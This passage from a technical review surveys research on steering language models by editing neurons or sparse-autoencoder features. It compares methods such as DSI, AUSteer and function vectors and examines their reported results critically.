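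The triangle of three features in two neurons illustrates the effect of the penalty. Suppose that the autoencoder has learned the three directions W₁, W₂ and W₃, and that the activations are h = W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). We can describe h exactly as "feature 2 at strength 1" or, because the three directions sum to zero, as "feature 1 at strength 1, feature 2 at strength 2 and feature 3 at strength 1". The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single feature. Looking at the two neurons separately would not have revealed that only one feature was present.

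Control then works much as it did with the sentiment unit, by finding the unit for the concept and setting its value. Raising feature 2 from 1 to 3 adds 2·W₂, or (−1, 1.74), to the activations, so editing one learned unit changes both neurons. Ernst and colleagues point out that in real models, too, features that are sparse in the learned set are dense in neurons. Steering with a sparse autoencoder is therefore also steering along a direction, and the autoencoder supplies a set of directions to choose from.

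The catalogue doesn't remove interference, because the directions overlap in the network itself. Someone also has to label each learned feature by working out what it represents, usually from the texts that activate it. Huang and colleagues had already found errors in this kind of labelling when they tested GPT-4's explanations of ordinary neurons.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that tests steering methods on several hundred concepts in open-ended text. Sparse autoencoders did worse at steering than a set of simple baselines. This was disappointing because their appeal was partly the promise of precise control.

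Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their reply a partial rebuttal. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, steering came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices. This suggests that much of the earlier shortfall came from picking the wrong features or describing them badly. GPT-4's explanations of neurons had failed in a similar way.

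However, the improvement weakens one argument for sparse autoencoders, which is that training one is supposed to produce a set of features without labelled data. If finding the right feature takes labelled examples of the concept, researchers could use those examples to compute a difference in means and skip training the autoencoder. The autoencoder would still be useful if its directions steer better or have clearer meanings than differences in means. Jørgensen and Hansen offer some support for the clearer meanings. Even when they used only the parts of their procedure based on interpretability, the selected features were "surprisingly causal" of their labels.

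They also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for this kind of steering, contrary to an earlier study by Wang and colleagues. Sparsity is supposed to separate the meanings that a neuron mixes together. If autoencoders with many features active at once steer just as well, good control may depend less on giving every unit a single meaning than the theory of superposition suggests.

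## Can small sets of neurons steer current models?

Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that steering doesn't depend on units with a single meaning. If so, the network's own neurons are worth reconsidering as targets. Since 2024, researchers have edited sets of between a handful and a few thousand neurons in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### Neurons that set the language

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for neurons that determine which language a model writes in. They adapted Suau and colleagues' search for expert units, using 500 texts in each of six languages. They used each neuron's average activation over all tokens in a text instead of its highest activation. The average favours neurons that stay active throughout the text.

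They also kept the neurons at both ends of the ranking, the 1,000 most active on the target language and the 1,000 least active on it. They clamped all 2,000 at their median values for the target language, which raises the first group and holds down the second. Together, the two groups make up 0.9% of the neurons in the smallest model and about 0.15% in Llama 2 7B.

Each model then wrote 100 texts without a prompt, and a classifier identified their language. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

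| Model | No edit | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

Clamping the bottom neurons sometimes steered the model more effectively than clamping the top ones. For Chinese in BLOOM, clamping the top neurons lowered the share of Chinese text from 6% to 1%, while clamping the bottom ones raised it to 89%. A search for neurons that activate on Chinese would have missed the bottom neurons.

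The classifier checks only the language, and some of the texts are poor. The published Spanish sample from XGLM is just a list of South American countries in which Paraguay appears three times. Clamping far more neurons eventually made the text collapse.

Llama 2 did much better when it had something to translate. The prompt asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming one. Clamping the German neurons raised the share of German answers from 0% to 66%, and BLEU rose from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" instead of translating.

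Naming a language in the prompt removed most of the effect of clamping. When the prompt asked for German, clamping the neurons for Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese produced the corresponding language at most 3% of the time. The one large exception was a prompt for Japanese, where clamping the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time.

The same test also clearly shows the damage from clamping. Llama 2 already wrote German 96% of the time when asked to, so clamping the German neurons could correct almost nothing, yet it lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4.

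### Gendered and gender-neutral text

In 2024, Tang and colleagues published another method for finding language neurons. It measures how often each neuron is active in each language and selects those with low entropy, meaning that most of their activity is in one or a few languages. A neuron with 90% of its activity in French and 10% in German has an entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split between the two languages.

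*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) applied that method to gender and compared it with the researchers' own. They looked for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their score for each neuron combines three comparisons between one gender's sentences and the rest: the difference in mean activation in standard deviations, the same difference relative to the other genders' mean, and how much more often the neuron is active.

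To get feminine text, the researchers switched off the masculine and neutral neurons, but they also prompted the model to rewrite the sentence in a feminine form. Any gain from the edit was therefore in addition to what the prompt had already achieved.

By word counts, the edit improved control over gender very little. The largest gain for a target gender was in Llama, where feminine words rose from 7.55% to 8.44% of the text, or about one extra feminine word in every eight sentences. In Qwen, the same edit raised the share from 7.98% to 8.15%. When Llama wrote masculine text, the edit raised the share of feminine words from 0.89% to 1.54%, but the paper lists the change as −0.65, with the wrong sign.

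The share of gendered words is an awkward measure because it depends on answer length. Editing the neurons found by Tang and colleagues' method raised the share of neutral words in Qwen's neutral rewrites from 14.2% to 20.0%. But the number of neutral words per answer hardly changed, from 2.08 to 2.15, so most of the rise came from answers being about a quarter shorter. For feminine rewrites, the same method lengthened the answers from about 26 words to 44, so its edits evidently affected much more than gender.

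Human judges saw a clearer benefit from the edit by You and colleagues. Two annotators rated 200 outputs with the edit and 200 without it. They found the right gender in 85% and 87% of the unedited outputs, and in 99% and 94% of the edited ones. One annotator thought the edited outputs preserved the meaning slightly more often than the unedited ones, but the other thought they preserved it less often (86%, compared with 93%).

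The published examples show that meaning can get lost. Given "The chairwoman announced her decision to the board members", the edited model wrote "The man communicated his decision to the board", which has the correct gender but omits the job title. A neutral rewrite of a sentence about a fireman contains the ungrammatical phrase "rescued the child escape".

The study didn't include a test that switched off the same number of random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in ratings depends on which neurons were switched off. Neither You and colleagues nor Kojima and colleagues compared their neurons with a steering vector for the same property, so their results are not evidence that neurons work better than steering vectors.

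### Choosing neurons together

Ernst and colleagues did make such a comparison. They used 12 tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's capital, translating an English word into French, or finding the fruit among "date, penguin, reindeer". A model that sees only "Ecuador" usually fails because it doesn't know what to do with the word. Ten worked examples in the prompt solve this problem. Their method, Distributed Sparse Interventions or DSI, tries to get the same result by editing neurons:

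1. Run the model on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. For each neuron, subtract the second average activation from the first to get a difference a′.
2. On the prompts without examples, compute the gradient g, which shows how fast the correct answer's score rises with each neuron's activation. The predicted effect of an edit is g·a′.
3. Select the n neurons with the largest predicted effects and give each a strength s of 1.
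4. With these edits in place, compute the gradients again, adjust the strengths and exchange neurons if that improves the answers. Repeat this up to 50 times, then start again from other values.
5. On a new prompt without examples, add s·a′ to each selected neuron at the last token.

If a neuron averages 0.9 with examples and 0.4 without, a′ is 0.5. With a gradient of 2, the predicted increase in the correct answer's score is 1. Ordinary gradients can be erratic in deep networks, so DSI uses a modified version. For example, it treats the ratio between an activation function's output and its input as fixed.

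Each neuron here is one number in the output of an attention head, which is one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. Each head outputs 128 or 256 numbers, and a whole model has between about 70,000 and 147,000 of these neurons.

Step 4 is needed because edits interact. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which one neuron holds the input x, two later neurons copy it, and the output is the product of the copies. If we add d₁ to the first neuron and d₂ to one of the copies, the output is

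(x + d₁ + d₂)·(x + d₁)

Let x be 0. Adding 1 to the first neuron alone gives an output of 1, and adding 1 to both the neuron and its copy gives 2. Adding 1 to the copy alone gives 0, because the other copy is still 0. A search that tests one neuron at a time would therefore discard the copy, even though editing it doubles the effect of the first edit. Once the first edit is in place, the gradient for the copy is no longer zero, so step 4 can find the copy.

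Ernst and colleagues took the 16 neurons in Llama 3.2 with the largest predicted effects on translation into French and edited some of them one at a time. Some of these edits lowered the correct answer's score. The best editing strength differed from neuron to neuron, and it changed when they edited a second neuron in another layer.

Most of the earlier searches, including those by Bau and colleagues and by Suau and colleagues, ranked neurons separately and then edited the top ones together. Such a ranking can include neurons that make the result worse and leave out neurons that help only in combination. Even when a set works, that doesn't show that each neuron in it represents the task by itself.

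### Do 64 neurons beat a steering vector?

Ernst and colleagues compared DSI with Todd and colleagues' function vectors. A function vector combines the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most across many tasks, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream at one layer. The table gives average accuracy on prompts without examples. The answer is one of the words in the prompt in the "extractive" tasks but not in the "abstractive" tasks.

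| Method | Llama 3.2, abstractive | Llama 3.2, extractive | Qwen 3, abstractive | Qwen 3, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Function vector, best layer | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 64 neurons, without step 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 64 neurons, full method | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

In a third model, Gemma 3, the full method reached 0.86 and 0.96. Gemma 3 has an extra normalisation step after each attention layer, so function vectors don't fit its architecture.

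The comparison favours DSI, which optimises its neurons and strengths on the correct answers for each task. A function vector is an average and is not optimised in this way. Without the repeated optimisation (third row), 64 neurons still beat function vectors, but the lead shrinks by 60% to 72%. Even that version uses gradients from the task and a fitted overall strength, so the comparison is still unequal. A fair test would optimise a dense vector for each task in the same way as DSI.

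The experiment shows that editing a few neurons is enough. When Ernst and colleagues let DSI edit as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates (2,560 to 4,096), accuracy rose by at most 0.03. In Qwen, sets of 4 to 32 neurons were enough for many tasks.

However, these neuron edits also shift the residual stream along particular directions. An attention layer multiplies the heads' outputs by a weight matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Adding d to one neuron therefore adds d times a fixed vector to the stream, as it does for a feed-forward neuron. If all 64 neurons are in one layer, their added vectors sum to one steering vector with exactly the same effect. This holds for Llama and Qwen, but only approximately for Gemma because of its extra normalisation.

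Ernst and colleagues found that a single layer was enough for sets of 64 neurons or more. Smaller sets worked clearly better when the neurons were spread over several layers, in which case the edit amounts to one vector per layer. Their result contradicts the assumption that good steering requires changing thousands of neurons along one global direction, but is compatible with the view that models represent tasks as directions, because changing 64 neurons may be enough to produce a good direction.

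These accuracies all count only the first token of the answer. To test longer text, Ernst and colleagues used AxBench, with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model judged how strongly each answer expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. DSI did about as well as recent dense methods when it used as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and 1,024 neurons were enough for this. Smaller sets scored lower, though Ernst and colleagues still describe 64 neurons as on par with dense baselines.

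The selected neurons were often not specific to one concept. Across 150 concepts that DSI steered successfully in the larger model, using 256 neurons for each, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. These shared neurons made up at least a quarter of each set on average, although the concepts were as different as night-time themes and court orders. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the model express concepts in general. The remaining neurons were more informative, since related concepts tended to share more of them.

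### Better results from editing less

Using a steering vector can also work less well than changing a single neuron if the vector changes neurons that should be left alone. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested this in Llama 2 7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without an edit, the model answered 70.52% correctly. Steering all 128 outputs of one attention head raised this to 73.70%, but steering only output 84 raised it to 74.53%. Steering four helpful outputs together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

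The result for output 84 is the best of 32 tried in this head, so chance may have helped it. In the published example, the edit makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely on a question whose answer is "yes". It may push every answer towards "yes", which would also raise accuracy if the model says "no" too often. Separate accuracies for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no" would show whether this is happening.

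Feng and colleagues then built a method, AUSteer, that chooses up to 100 activations from the whole model. It compares pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each activation is higher for the good one. If r is the share of pairs in which it is higher and r is more than half, the edit is

a := a + α·r·a

where α is the overall strength. If the activation is usually lower for good answers, the edit shrinks it instead. Counting pairs has the advantage that layers with large activations don't dominate the ranking.

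The scaling step can move negative activations in the wrong direction, and attention outputs often include them. Suppose an activation averages −1 for good answers and −2 for bad ones. Because the average is higher for good answers, the formula increases the activation's magnitude. With α·r at 0.5, a value of −1.5 becomes −2.25, which is further from the average for good answers. Feng and colleagues still report that AUSteer beats methods that steer hundreds or thousands of activations, on tasks that include commonsense reasoning, mathematics and open-ended text.

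These results are evidence against the particular vectors that earlier methods used, but not against steering with directions in general, because a direction with zero weight on the harmful neurons would avoid the problem.

### A challenge to the case for new units

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features for tracing circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. They found that feed-forward neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. This challenges the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that a network's own neurons are not a sparse enough basis.

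The method uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes, and needs no extra training. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In questions that require two steps, such as going from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, Austin, small sets of neurons represented separate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

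*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a later paper, found an even smaller set. It started with 1,024 candidate neurons in Pythia-1B and narrowed them to a circuit of 18 feed-forward neurons plus attention heads. All 18 ranked in the top 35 by two different estimates of importance, so the choice doesn't seem to depend much on the method. But when one neuron affects the output through another in a later layer, gradient estimates have to divide the credit between them, and according to the paper, there is no clearly unbiased way to do this.

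Arora and colleagues' finding is the most direct challenge to the case for learned directions among the results in current models. If a circuit can be described with as few neurons as autoencoder features, getting a smaller circuit is no reason to train an autoencoder. However, the neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. The 100 neurons that control agreement may also take part in many other behaviours, as we would expect from superposition. Testing whether they are useful for control would require editing them and measuring the effect on text where agreement isn't involved.

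### Training a model for single-neuron control

Another option is to train the model so that its neurons have clearer meanings from the start. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) changed the transformer so that most layers keep only the 64 largest entries of the hidden state, out of 1,024 or 2,048, and set the rest to zero. They phased in this limit over the first fifth of training and left the last two layers unrestricted. Because the rule acts on each coordinate separately, it gives the residual stream a privileged basis.

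The coordinates became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues found that their activity spread much less widely over the vocabulary than in ordinary models of the same depth. By the end of training, one coordinate responded to the word "work" in nearly every layer, so an experimenter could follow the same neuron through the network.

The control test added a constant, typically between 5 and 30, to one neuron at every token while the model continued "Once upon a time". The evidence is one sample for each of four neurons, with no success rate. The "science" neuron produced a readable story about scientists. The "work" neuron produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and a huge engine, and the "number" neuron produced little except number words and punctuation.

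The restriction also made the model worse. At the largest size, perplexity on held-out text rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.06% to 32.62%, where guessing among four answers would give about 25%. The paper describes the differences at this size as "just a few points", which is true of some of the tests but not of ARC-Easy.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a similar tradeoff with a different restriction. Most of the weights in its models are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. The models' circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduces capability as it improves interpretability. Both studies suggest that training can make concepts line up with single neurons, but neither restriction helps someone control a model that already exists.
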